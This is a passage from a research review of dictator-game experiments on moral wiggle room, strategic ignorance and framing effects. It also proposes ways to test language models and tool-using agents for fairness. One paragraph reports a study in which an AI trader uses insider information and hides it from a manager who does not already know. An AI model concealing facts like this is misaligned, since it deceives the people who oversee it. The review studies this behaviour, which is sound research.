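**Fair splits.** An observer that punishes a 15:15 split as often as a 20:10 split is not enforcing fairness. The 15:15 rounds in *Outraged AI* showed that the models' high punishment rates were not indiscriminate. Researchers should add unequal splits that are arguably fair, such as 20:10 when the divider did two thirds of the work, and 14:16, where the divider was generous. A model that punishes both is reacting to any unequal split. If it accepts both but punishes a divider who took 20 points for half of the work, it at least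 distinguishes unfair treatment from inequality.

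## Hidden payoffs: whether agents avoid learning whom they hurt

In Kriss and colleagues' study, reluctant punishers avoided the chance to punish when they had an excuse. Dictators may similarly avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient. The hidden-payoff game gives them that option, which helps show whether they care about the recipient's outcome or only about appearing fair.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, introduced the game with these payoffs, in dollars:

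| Option | Conflict state (dictator / recipient) | Aligned state (dictator / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 / 1 | 6 / 5 |
| B | 5 / 5 | 5 / 1 |

The dictator always earns a dollar more from A. The two states are equally likely, and the dictator can click a button to reveal the state for free. In a separate baseline, dictators knew they were in the conflict state.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students, half of them dictators. They report both sets of results:

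| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose B when the conflict was known | 74% | 78% |
| Chose B in the conflict state when payoffs were hidden | 37% | 22% |
| Chose B after looking and finding a conflict | 75% | 40% |
| Chose without looking | 44% | 53% |

These results are surprising because, under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, everyone who would choose B in the baseline should look. In the conflict state, A has a utility of 6 − 5*b*, where *b* is the weight on being ahead, and B has a utility of 5, so the dictator prefers B if *b* is above 0.2. Without looking, A is worth 6 − 3*b* on average and B is worth 5 − 2*b*, so the dictator takes A. If a dictator with *b* above 0.2 looks, they choose B in the conflict state and A in the aligned state, for an average utility of 5.5 − 0.5*b*. This is more than 6 − 3*b* whenever *b* is above 0.2.

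Only 26% of Dana and colleagues' baseline dictators took A, but when dictators could choose whether to look at the other person's payoff, 44% did not look. Ignorance gave these dictators moral wiggle room, a feature of the situation that lets people act selfishly while still seeming fair. Dana and colleagues concluded that many of the fair dictators in the baseline mainly disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, and in their subtitle they call this "an illusory preference for fairness". That label does not fit everyone, since more than half of the dictators who could look did so, and three quarters of those who found a conflict gave up the dollar.

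### Protecting a self-image

Choosing not to know seems a poor excuse, because the dictator knows that the ignorance was deliberate. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain how it could still work. (They published a later version as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017).) In their model, people learn about their own character partly by observing what they do. A person's utility has three parts:

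*u* = *a*(θ*W* − *c*) − *kI* + μE[θ]

Here *a* is 1 if the person helps and 0 if not, *W* is the benefit to others, *c* is the cost of helping, and θ is how much the person really cares about others. *I* is 1 if the person gets the information, which costs *k*. The last term is self-image, where E[θ] is what an observer would infer about θ from the person's behavior and μ is how much the person cares about that inference. The observer can be the same person later, when they no longer remember why they acted as they did.

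Knowingly harming someone is what a completely selfish person would do, so it produces the worst image. Staying ignorant is less damaging, because people who care somewhat about others also do it. Suppose a dictator values each of the recipient's dollars at 5 cents and puts these dollar values on self-image:

| What the dictator does | Own money | Value of the recipient's money | Self-image | Total |
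|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, finds a conflict, chooses A | 6.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 6.05 |
| Looks, finds a conflict, chooses B | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 6.15 |
| Looks, finds the aligned state, chooses A | 6.00 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 7.15 |
| Chooses A without looking | 6.00 | 0.15 on average | 0.60 | 6.75 |

This dictator would choose B if they knew about the conflict. But looking is worth only 6.65 on average, so they prefer not to know and would pay up to 10 cents to avoid finding out. The image values in this example are assumed, whereas Grossman and van der Weele derive them from how people of each type behave. They prove that an equilibrium with deliberate ignorance exists if a conflict is likely enough and information is neither too expensive nor too hard to avoid. Their model also has an equilibrium in which people who care about their image do not stay ignorant, so it does not guarantee deliberate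 ignorance.

They tested the idea in two experiments. In one, some dictators could look at the hidden payoffs before choosing, while others first had to say what they would do in each state and could look only afterwards. Of those who could look before choosing, 54% stayed ignorant, compared with 26% of those who could look only afterwards. If dictators wanted the information in order to choose well, they should have looked more often beforehand. Once they had stated their choices, ignorance could no longer excuse them, and many looked out of curiosity.

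In the other experiment, with larger payoffs, dictators had to pay €0.50 to stay ignorant, and 12% did so. With only 33 dictators in that condition, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%. Some people also pay to leave a dictator game altogether. When ignorance was free, three of the eleven dictators who chose it said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice".

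Grossman and van der Weele favor self-image over concern about what others think because the dictators were anonymous. But three dictators who looked and then chose the selfish option claimed ignorance in the questionnaire, so they apparently cared what the experimenter thought. In *What's moral wiggle room?* (2024), Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues argue that social image is the main cause and that self-image has little or no effect. They add, as secondary causes, that selfishness seems less inappropriate when the harm is uncertain and that people expect to feel less guilty about it.

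### Inattention, confusion and defaults

Some people may not look because they are lazy, confused or not paying attention. In the aligned state of the original experiment, a third of the dictators who chose without looking picked B, which cost them a dollar without improving the recipient's expected payoff.

Larson and Capra suspected that the button itself was a problem, since clicking it took effort and delayed the payment, while staying ignorant required no action. They instead had dictators open one of two folders, so looking and not looking took the same effort. About half still chose ignorance, but the result is imprecise because there were so few dictators.

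Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated image from other causes more directly, using 4,626 participants across four studies. In their control condition, the money that would have gone to the dictator went to another participant instead. A dictator who wants to look fair can then look and make the fair choice at no personal cost, so image gives them no reason to avoid the information. Everything else about the decision stays the same. The table gives the percentage who chose without looking:

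| Version of the game | Dictator's own money at stake (%) | Only other people's money at stake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original structure, study 1 | 67 | 55 |
| Original structure, study 2 | 72 | 55 |
| Original structure, study 3 | 65 | 52 |
| Original structure, study 4 (students) | 62 | 41 |
| A and B pay the first player the same, study 3 | 47 | 45 |
| The same, but with a required choice about looking, study 3 | 25 | 20 |

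In study 4, avoidance fell by 21 percentage points from 62% when the dictator's own money was no longer at stake, so image can explain about a third of the avoidance. In the other three studies, image explains between 19% and 24% of it. The usual method, which compares the share who avoid information with the share who are selfish when they know the payoffs, would have attributed more than half of the avoidance to image.

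The last two rows suggest that inattention, confusion and laziness explain much of the rest. When both options paid the dictator the same, 47% still didn't look. Requiring participants to choose explicitly whether to look cut this to 25%. Concern for image cannot explain the drop, because the dictators had no selfish option to hide. Participants were not generally careless, though. When Exley and Kessler showed them an aligned state, 98% chose the option that was better for both players.

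Defaults have large effects in the original game too. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes an experiment by Grossman in which far fewer dictators stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to see the payoffs, and fewer still when they saw the payoffs unless they declined. Putting the decision to look on its own screen substantially reduced ignorance in a second experiment, but a similar change made almost no difference in a third.

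People looked more often after choosing, when the information was no longer useful, and laziness does not easily explain this. Having to consider both states first may also have made the game clearer. The two lines of research are therefore compatible, since some people avoid information to protect their image, while others who don't look may just have overlooked the option. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined many such experiments and found average avoidance of 40%, which includes both kinds of people.

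### Hua's registered study of a language model

Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, plans to give the game to a language model. Hua reasons that if avoidance depends on protecting a self-image, a model without one should not avoid the information. The plan has three main conditions:

- **Full information.** The model sees both players' payoffs before choosing.
- **Hidden information.** The model can reveal the payoffs for free or choose without them.
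- **Self-only placebo.** All the payoffs go to the model's own role, so looking has no moral relevance.

Hua combines the conditions with six prompt frames, none of which mentions whether to look at the hidden payoffs. One tells the model only to complete the task as instructed. Three others tell it to maximize its payoff, follow widely accepted fairness norms, or consider that several norms may apply. A fifth tells it that observers will record a judgment of its fairness, and the last provides people's ratings of informed and uninformed choices.

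The model shows moral wiggle room only if it both reveals payoffs less often when another party is affected than in the placebo and chooses selfishly more often when payoffs are hidden than when they are known. Hua predicts that it will meet neither criterion. Hua treats differences of at least 10 percentage points as meaningful. Each combination of frame and condition gets 40 runs, and Hua will add another 40 if differences reach that threshold or the pattern remains unclear.

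In June 2026, the registry still listed *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* as in development, with an end date of December 31. No results appear to be public.

#### Possible problems with the design

The plan has no payoff table, so it is unclear whether its payoffs match those in the original game. It describes both options as having the same expected payoff before the model looks. In the original game, this is true for the recipient, who gets $3 on average either way, but not for the dictator, who gets $6 from one option and $5 from the other. If it were also true for the dictator, and one option still paid it more in the conflict state, the other would have to pay it more in the aligned state. Looking would then help the dictator earn more, which the plan rules out elsewhere. The description therefore probably refers to the recipient's payoff.

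The placebo could also lead a model to look more often for reasons unrelated to avoidance. Hua keeps the payoff structure constant across conditions. If the model also receives the recipient's share in the placebo, A pays it 7 in the conflict state and 11 in the aligned state, while B pays 10 and 6. Choosing without looking then earns at most 9 on average, while looking earns 10.5. A payoff-maximizing model would have a reason to look in the placebo but not in the real game, and could meet the first criterion for this reason alone.

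The second criterion would exclude that model, because it would choose A whether or not the payoffs were hidden. But a model could meet both criteria without protecting any image if it chose fairly when it saw the payoffs and looked them up only when its own money depended on them. Adding Exley and Kessler's control, in which both payoffs go to other people, would help identify such a model.

Forty runs per condition is also a small sample for a 10-point threshold. If the model reveals the payoffs about half the time, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 10 points will often occur by chance. With 80 runs per condition, the standard error is still about 8 points. It is smaller if the model reveals the payoffs nearly always or almost never.

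More runs would not show whether other models behave the same way. Ma (2024) found that giving in dictator games varied substantially between models and between prompts, with no clear pattern.

Hua will also ask people to judge selfish and fair choices made with and without the information. Hua predicts in one part of the plan that people will blame uninformed dictators less, and in another that they will blame them more. Recipients in Grossman and van der Weele's study judged a selfish choice less harshly when the dictator had not looked.

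### Whether a model has an image to protect

Hua's argument depends on the premise that language models lack identity, emotions and a moral self-concept, but the plan does not test this premise. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, also assume that machines face no moral cost, though they study people who hand dishonest tasks to AI.

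Even if the premise is true, finding a model that always looks would not show that self-image causes avoidance in people, because models differ from people in many other ways. For example, a model doesn't get bored or want to leave the laboratory early, and Exley and Kessler's results suggest that these are among the causes of avoidance in people.

The premise may also be too strong. The game depends on whether a model's choices are affected by how they would look, which can happen without feelings. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an AI trader that receives a secret tip about a merger, trades on it and is later asked whether it knew. The researchers varied whether the manager reading the answer already knew about the tip. When she did not, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for a Gemma model and 13 points higher for a Qwen model,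 even though concealment brought no payoff.

This resembles concern about social image, which Fahrenwaldt and colleagues consider the main cause of moral wiggle room in people. But the models may have learned only that lying is pointless when the reader knows the truth. A follow-up test of how the prompt described the reader's belief was inconclusive. The experiment also did not examine whether a model avoids information about itself or about the effects of its choices.

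Finding moral wiggle room in a model would not prove that it has a self-image, because it could avoid looking at the hidden payoffs for other reasons. If human writing treats ignorance as an excuse, the model may have learned that a selfish choice is more acceptable when it is uninformed. The model may also recognize the game, since Dana and colleagues' paper has more than 2,000 citations, and reproduce the published result.

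Grossman and van der Weele's timing experiment offers a better test of the premise. In some runs, researchers could let the model look at the hidden payoffs before it chooses. In others, it could look only after committing to a choice for each possible state. A model that looks in order to choose better should look less often after choosing. If it looks more often then, as people did, it may have been avoiding the information beforehand because it would have affected the choice. To check whether the model is imitating people, researchers could tell it that people look less often after choosing and see whether the pattern reverses.

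### Revealing as a tool call

Many AI agents can use tools. The model writes a request, called a tool call, and software carries it out and returns the result. The hidden-payoff game is easy to adapt for such agents because a log of their tool calls shows whether they checked the hidden payoffs before choosing.

Suppose an agent books time on a shared computer cluster for its user. Slot A saves the user $6 and slot B saves $5. The choice also affects another team, which saves $1 with A and $5 with B in the conflict state, or $5 with A and $1 with B in the aligned state. The prompt lists these payoffs and gives each state a 50% chance. The agent has one tool that shows how each slot affects the other team and another that makes the booking. It has no instruction to check the effect on the other team.

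Each combination of looking and choosing has several possible meanings:

| Does the agent look? | Slot booked | What this can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and finds a conflict | B (fair) | It wants the other team to do well, follows a fairness rule, wants to appear fair or suspects a test |
| Yes, and finds a conflict | A (selfish) | It checks things thoroughly but puts its user's savings first |
| Yes, and finds the aligned state | A | Little about fairness, since A is better for both |
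| Yes, and finds the aligned state | B | It misread the result or assumes that taking less is always fair |
| No | A | It gives no weight to the other team, avoids an inconvenient fact, missed the tool or is saving calls |
| No | B | It wrongly assumes that giving up a dollar helps the other team |

Booking A without looking suggests moral wiggle room only if the same agent usually books B when told in the prompt that there is a conflict. An agent that books A in both cases puts its user's savings first, perhaps out of loyalty.

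Researchers can also make an uninformed choice more revealing by changing the odds. At even odds, a selfish agent and an inequality-averse agent with *b* = 0.6 would both book A if they could not look. This treats the user's savings as the agent's own payoff. If the chance of a conflict is 90%, A is worth 6 − 4.6*b*, or 3.24, to the inequality-averse agent, and B is worth 5 − 0.4*b*, or 4.76. That agent would then book B without looking, while the selfish one would still book A.

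#### Why always looking may not be fairness

Developers want agents to gather information before they act, and a tool call takes an agent almost no effort. An agent that always checks the effect on the other team may therefore do so because it checks everything, whether or not it cares about that team.

Researchers could measure thoroughness by adding a second tool that returns irrelevant information, such as which room the computers are in. If the agent uses the irrelevant tool in 95% of runs and the tool about the other team in 97%, concern for the team can explain little of its checking. If the rates are 10% and 97%, the agent is selecting information that matters to someone, though it may still be following a trained habit of checking for harm to others.

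Charging for the information would also show how much an agent values it. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, looking is worth 2.5*b* − 0.5 dollars to an agent with *b* above 0.2, if the fee comes from a separate budget. An agent with *b* = 0.6 should pay up to a dollar, and one with *b* = 0.4 up to 50 cents. An agent that looks only when the information is free may be thorough without valuing the outcome much. Researchers could also vary what B costs the user, since *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2013) found that people stay ignorant more often when the fair option costs them more.

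Looking also has to affect the choice. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas with and without a statement of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision both times in 84% of 100 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 88% of 98. The models were not necessarily ignoring the consequences, which may have been fairly obvious without the statement. But an agent that looks and then books A in both states has not used the information to help the other team.

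Several controls from the human experiments can also be used with agents. In one version, both savings could go to other teams, so that the agent has no reason to favor its user. If the agent looks just as rarely in this version, it probably isn't avoiding the information out of loyalty to the user. In another version, the booking page could show the effects on the other team unless the agent asks to hide them. An agent that had merely overlooked the tool would then see the information, and an agent that hid it would be doing so deliberately.

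The tool's name also matters. An agent offered a tool called "check harm to others" may suspect a test and use the tool for that reason. A neutral name, such as "view slot details", is less likely to reveal the test, but the agent then needs to know from the prompt what the details contain. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't look may simply not know what it could learn.

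## How the options and the wording change giving

In the hidden-payoff game, many people stop acting fairly once they can choose not to see the other player's payoff. Dictators also give less when experimenters add options that hide no information, and sometimes when only the description of the options changes.

This is a problem for anyone who treats a gift as a measure of how much the dictator values fair outcomes. If a diner prefers soup to salad and the restaurant adds steak to the menu, the diner may switch to steak but has no reason to switch to salad. Similarly, a dictator who would rather give 20 units than nothing should not switch to giving nothing when the game adds an option to take money from the recipient.

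### Games that allow taking

List tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the baseline version, dictators could only give away some or all of the extra money. In two other versions, they could also take money from the recipient, $1 in one and up to $5 in the other. In the last version, dictators could again take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by spending half an hour handling a charity's mail.

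| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The share of dictators who gave fell by half when they could take a single dollar, which the Fehr-Schmidt formula does not predict. Under the formula, a dictator whose weight on being ahead (*b*) is above 0.5 gives $2.50 in every version, which leaves both players with $7.50. A dictator with a lower *b* gives nothing in the baseline and takes as much as the rules allow in the other versions. The taking option should therefore affect only the people who would have given nothing, and 71% should give in every version.

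List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 dictators in the second version took the dollar. Roughly 45% therefore neither gave nor took, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the baseline. The option to take may have led some people who would otherwise have given to keep their money, even though they didn't take the dollar, but the groups are small enough that this difference could be chance.

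Nicholas Bardsley had already found that a taking option reduces giving, in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. He also ran games in which dictators could only take. His subjects' choices did not fit any theory in which people care only about how the money ends up divided. Under such a theory, someone who willingly gives money to a recipient would not take any from the same recipient.

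List suggests that the option to take changes what giving nothing means. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but it can show some restraint when the dictator could have taken instead.

### Paying to leave the game

Some people would rather not play. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let dictators leave a $10 game and take $9 instead. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third of participants across two studies were willing to leave.

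A selfish dictator should stay and keep $10, and a generous one should stay and give some of it away. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain leaving either, because it gives leaving a utility of 9 − 9*b* and keeping everything a utility of 10 − 10*b*, which is higher for any *b* below 1. The people who left must have wanted something other than a particular division of the money, such as freedom from the recipient's expectations.

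In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2006), 74% of subjects shared when they had to play a sharing game, but significantly fewer shared when they could avoid it. Paying people more to enter raised the total amount shared but lowered the average gift among those who entered, because the payment mostly attracted people who shared little. An AI agent that can choose its counterparties could likewise share whenever somebody asks but prefer deals in which nobody will ask.

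### Moral words and norm ratings

Experimenters can also keep the options the same and change how they describe them. In strategic games, the wording may affect what players expect of each other. For example, people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in one called the "Wall Street Game", perhaps only because the first name makes them expect more cooperation. In a dictator game, the recipient makes no choice, so any effect of the wording on giving must have another cause.

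One common test compares giving with taking when both lead to the same possible divisions. The money starts either with the dictator, who decides how much to give, or with the recipient, in which case the dictator decides how much to take. *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) reports that an early study found dictators left recipients with more in the taking version. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found a similar effect in 2013 when the two players started with equal amounts, and they could predict it from people's ratings of how socially appropriate each choice was. However, five later studies did not find this difference.

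Ratings of this kind can explain why giving changes when the payoffs do not. Let a dictator's utility be

*U* = *m* + *hN*

where *m* is the dictator's own money, *N* is how appropriate people consider the choice, from −1 to 1, and *h* is how much the dictator cares about that, in dollars. The table applies this to List's game, with invented ratings and *h* = 2. It counts the dictator's extra $5 and anything taken from the recipient:

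| Choice | Money | Rating if taking is impossible | Utility | Rating if taking is possible | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | 2.50 | 0.8 | 4.10 | 0.8 | 4.10 |
| Give nothing | 5.00 | −0.8 | 3.40 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Take $1 | 6.00 | n/a | n/a | −0.9 | 4.20 |

This dictator gives $2.50 in the first game and nothing in the second, although *h* is the same in both. Of the options available in both games, only giving nothing changes in value, because people consider it acceptable in the second game.

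Capraro and Vanzo tested a more direct change of wording. In their "extreme" dictator game, one player gets $0.50 and the other gets nothing, and the dictator decides which. The 567 participants saw the choice described with one of six words. Some chose between "steal" and "don't steal", for example, and others between "boost" and "don't boost". A separate group of 221 people rated how morally right or wrong each action was. The last column below shows how far apart the ratings of the generous and selfish actions were, compared with the gap for "boost". (Each rating ran from −1 to 1.)

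| Word | Let the other person have the money | Moral gap, relative to "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 0 |
| Give | about 9% | +0.11 |
| Donate | about 12% | +0.16 |
| Demand | about 15% | +0.28 |
| Take | about 15% | +0.44 |
| Steal | 29.5% | +0.77 |

(The four middle percentages and the moral gaps follow from the published regression results.)

The ratings put the six words in the same order as the choices did, and the raters had made no choices themselves, so they were not justifying their own behavior. This matching order is the main evidence, though only "steal" differed significantly from all the others. Capraro and Vanzo add that, for every pair of words, the ratings predict the difference in generosity at the same level of statistical significance as the words do. With only two words, the difference in moral ratings is just another way of labeling them, so this result was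 guaranteed and adds no evidence.

Wording affects other games too. In *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which responders turned down low ultimatum offers more often when the option was to "reject the proposer's offer" than when it was to "decrease the proposer's payoff". They also had GPT-4 score how positive the selfish and generous actions sounded in 61 sets of dictator-game instructions. The scores helped explain how many people gave, even after accounting for the payoffs.

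### Whether giving is an artifact of the experiment

Some economists think dictators give mainly because the experiment invites them to. Somebody in authority hands them money and asks whether they would like to share it with a person who got less. If this is why they give, their gifts are weak evidence of how generous they are elsewhere. Others think people follow real norms about sharing, and use the available options, the wording and the source of the money to work out which norm applies.

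Both views predict that dictators will give less when they can take, but their predictions differ more when the money is earned. If dictators do whatever the options seem to suggest, they should take about as much whether or not the money was earned, since the options are the same. In List's study, about half of the dictators took $4.50 or more when the money was a windfall, but only 28% took anything when the players had earned it, and two thirds neither gave nor took. A norm against taking what someone has worked for explains this difference better than the options do.

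However, the norm was not simply equal pay for equal work. Dictators had earned $10 and recipients $5 for the same task, and only 6% of dictators gave anything to narrow the difference.

If norms matter, ratings from uninvolved people should also predict the shifts in giving, as they did for the six words. In support of the other view, List points out that students who give money to strangers in laboratories rarely send anonymous cash to strangers in everyday life. The two views are hard to separate completely, because doing what an experimenter seems to want is also a norm.

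A dictator who gives because it is appropriate can still be intrinsically fair, but their fairness may not carry over to a setting where people consider it fine to keep the money. The same could be true of an AI agent, so it is important to know how its giving changes with the options and the wording.

### A taking option for language models

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) gave language models a game much like List's. Both players start with the same amount, and the model, as dictator, gets an additional sum. It can only give in one version, but can also take from the recipient in the other. Ma ran 10,000 trials on each of ten models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, all far behind the best models of late 2026. Every trial used a random persona with traits such as age, income and personality type.

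The taking option significantly lowered the average transfer in seven of the ten models, and also in DeepSeek-R1-70B, which Ma added as a check. It had no significant effect on the two Gemma models or the smallest Phi model.

This looks like the human result, but it is weaker evidence against a stable preference because Ma's average includes negative transfers. Suppose a model gives nothing in half its runs and 50% in the other half. When taking is allowed, it could take money in the runs where it would have given nothing and still give 50% in the rest. Its average would fall even though its giving hadn't changed. To compare models with List's dictators, researchers need to report how often a model gives something when it can take and when it can't.

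Some of Ma's prompts also said that the two players were strangers who would never interact, while others said that they would meet after the game. Eight of the ten models gave more when the prompt said the players would meet. This generosity could be strategic, so a prompt that doesn't rule out future contact may not measure intrinsic fairness.

The personas had less consistent effects. For example, personas with higher household incomes gave more in both Gemma models and two of the Llama models, but less in Qwen2.5-72B. None of the demographic or personality traits Ma analyzed significantly affected GPT-4o's giving, although the taking option did.

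The weaker models also made many arithmetic errors, and Ma kept only the trials in which the model calculated both players' payoffs correctly. This left 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the results for the weakest models come from an unusual selection of their answers.

Researchers could easily add an exit option, letting the model either play a $10 dictator game or accept $9 for its user without the recipient ever hearing about the game. If the model often chose the $9, its gifts in the ordinary game would look like a response to being asked. Researchers should also include a version in which the recipient is told that the model left. A model that leaves just as often in that version may prefer to avoid the decision, and is not trying to keep the recipient from finding out.

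### Rewording the prompt

Einwiller and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters when the game stays the same. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, one at a time.

Most answers clustered around an even split. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually had little effect, but longer ones from real products sometimes changed the answers. The system prompt for DeepSeek's assistant made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models noticeably more generous, and the one for xAI's Grok did the same for the Gemini, GPT and Llama models. The one for Claude had no significant effect on any of these models. Einwiller and colleagues plot these shifts without giving their sizes. They also list Llama among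 the models that system prompts did not significantly change, which is not entirely consistent with those results.

Claude and DeepSeek kept giving close to half when the amount or unit changed. Gemini gave a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The two terms mean the same thing, and it is hard to think of a norm that would require giving more when the name is abbreviated.

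Some of the variation may come from the method. Each model wrote a free-text answer and then converted it into numbers itself. If a model recorded the amount it kept as the amount it gave, the results would overstate or understate its generosity.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* also tested the answer format. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each made five decisions, one in the dictator game, one in each role of the ultimatum game, one in a public goods game and one in a game about risk. Asking the models to pick from 21 listed amounts instead of naming their own significantly changed 11 of the 20 average answers. Adding a persona changed the average answer in 36% of cases, and occupations did so more often (48%) than traits such as age and gender (26%).

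These percentages show how often an answer changed, but not by how much. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in every baseline run of the dictator game, and with no variation in the baseline, even a small shift would be statistically significant.

The same personas did not significantly change the paper's scores for the consistency of the models' preferences. A model can therefore choose consistently under each prompt and still express different preferences under different prompts.

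The paper recommends standard practices, such as using open-ended answers and leaving out personas unless the research needs them. These would make studies easier to compare, but they would not show whether a result depends on the standard prompt, and a developer's own system prompt will rarely look like one from an economics experiment.

### Whether models can predict how people respond

A model might change how much it gives because it has learned how people respond to different options and wording. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) tested this knowledge in GPT-4, now a very old model, in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*. They gave it the instructions from 108 human dictator games and asked how 1,000 people would choose.

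GPT-4 predicted the direction of some effects correctly but overestimated people's generosity. In standard games it predicted an average gift of 42%, compared with an actual 31%. It correctly expected fewer people to give when they could take, but predicted that dictators in those games would give 18% on average, when they actually took 17%. It also expected the word "steal" to produce the most generosity, but predicted that 55% would refuse to steal and 37% would boost the other person, compared with actual figures of 29.5% and 5%.

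GPT-4's training data, which ended in 2021, may have included reports of some of these experiments. But its predictions were not significantly more accurate for articles published before 2021 than for later ones, so simple recall is unlikely to explain the results.

A model that can predict how people respond may not respond the same way itself. Ma's study suggests that a model's predictions and its own choices can be close, at least when it plays a persona. In some trials the model played as a person with certain traits, and in others it predicted what such a person would do. The results were very similar, so a model playing a persona may in effect be predicting that person's choice.

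### What a shift says about a model

A model whose gifts change with the prompt may be following norms it infers from the context, or it may have no stable tendency to share. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the wording in two ways. They can make a neutral change, such as replacing "Bitcoin" with "BTC", which affects neither the payoffs nor the norms. They can also replace "don't boost" with "steal", which makes the selfish choice seem worse without changing the payoffs.

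| Agent | After a neutral rewording | After a change in the norms only |
|---|---|---|
| Values fair payoffs | Gives the same | Gives the same |
| Follows norms | Gives the same | Shifts in the direction that norm ratings predict |
| Has no settled disposition | Shifts | Shifts in no consistent direction |

By this test, Gemini 2.0 Flash looks unsettled in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment. Claude 3 Haiku passes the first half of the test, but the experiment included no change designed to alter the norms, so it cannot show whether the model valued even payoffs, followed a norm of equal sharing or applied a fixed rule.

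People who don't play the game should rate how appropriate each choice is. Asking the model for its own ratings, in a separate context, would also help. If its gifts follow its own ratings but not people's, it may be following norms it has misjudged.

Repeating one prompt many times cannot replace this test. Let σ_w be how much a model's average gift varies between neutral wordings and σ_r how much its answers vary when the wording stays the same. With *k* wordings and *n* runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

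√(σ_w²/*k* + σ_r²/(*kn*))

If σ_w is 15 percentage points and σ_r is 10, then 100 runs of a single wording have a standard error of about 15 points. Splitting the 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the standard error to about 5 points.

### A minimum set of variations

Before describing an agent as fair, a study should use at least ten neutral wordings of its basic game. These should vary the order of the options and the way the prompt writes the currency. The study should then make each of the following changes separately, using all ten wordings each time:

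| Change | What an agent that values fair payoffs should do |
|---|---|
| Use the system prompt that the agent will have at work | Give the same share |
| Ask it to choose from a list instead of naming an amount | Give the same share, if the list includes it |
| Let it take money from the recipient | Give as often as before |
| Let it leave for slightly less money, unseen | Stay and share |
| Describe the same final divisions as taking instead of giving | Leave the recipient with the same amount |
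| Set the game where people approve of keeping the money | Give the same share |

With ten runs per wording, the basic game and these six changes need 700 runs, far fewer than Ma used for one model. Every prompt should state that the players will never interact again.

If the agent's gifts stay about the same throughout, the researchers can reasonably describe it as fair without naming a setting. If only the last two changes affect its gifts, and norm ratings predict the direction of the effect, they should say which settings the agent is fair in. If the neutral wordings alone move its gifts from 10% to 60%, they should report that range, because an average of 35% would suggest a disposition the agent doesn't have.

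## How well the human findings replicate

How much people give depends on the wording, the options, the recipient and the country. The human average can therefore be a poor standard for judging how much a model gives, though researchers often use it.

An effect in human players may recur whenever researchers run the game, even if the usual explanation for it is wrong or people's choices in the game predict little about what they do elsewhere. Most evidence on whether the effects recur comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

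### Gifts in the dictator game

There is little doubt that people give in dictator games. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined 616 results from 129 papers. The average gift was 28% of the amount available, and only six results had an average of zero, according to *An Outline of the Dictator Game* (Lehtinen, 2024), a master's thesis that reviews this research.

Individuals differed a great deal. About 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The remaining 42% or so gave other amounts, which contradicts the Fehr-Schmidt formula. Nunnari and Pozzi note that economists still do not agree on plausible values for the formula's two weights.

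*Social preferences across different populations* used stricter rules, including only anonymous games with neutral wording, unearned money and at least $4 at stake, which left 144 results. The simple average gift was 25.3%. Less precise studies tended to report smaller gifts, and adjusting for this with a model raised the average to 30.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29.1% to 32.2%.

That narrow interval describes the uncertainty about the overall average, not how much human groups differ. Group averages ranged from 6% to 47%. Many human groups therefore fall outside the interval, so a model's average falling outside it doesn't show that the model is unlike people.

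#### Giving, taking and the size of the sum

Five studies mentioned earlier found that dictators were no more generous when they took money from the recipient than when they gave it. But Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments covering 7,262 decisions and found that recipients ended up with 35.5% of the money when dictators took it and 27.5% when dictators gave it.

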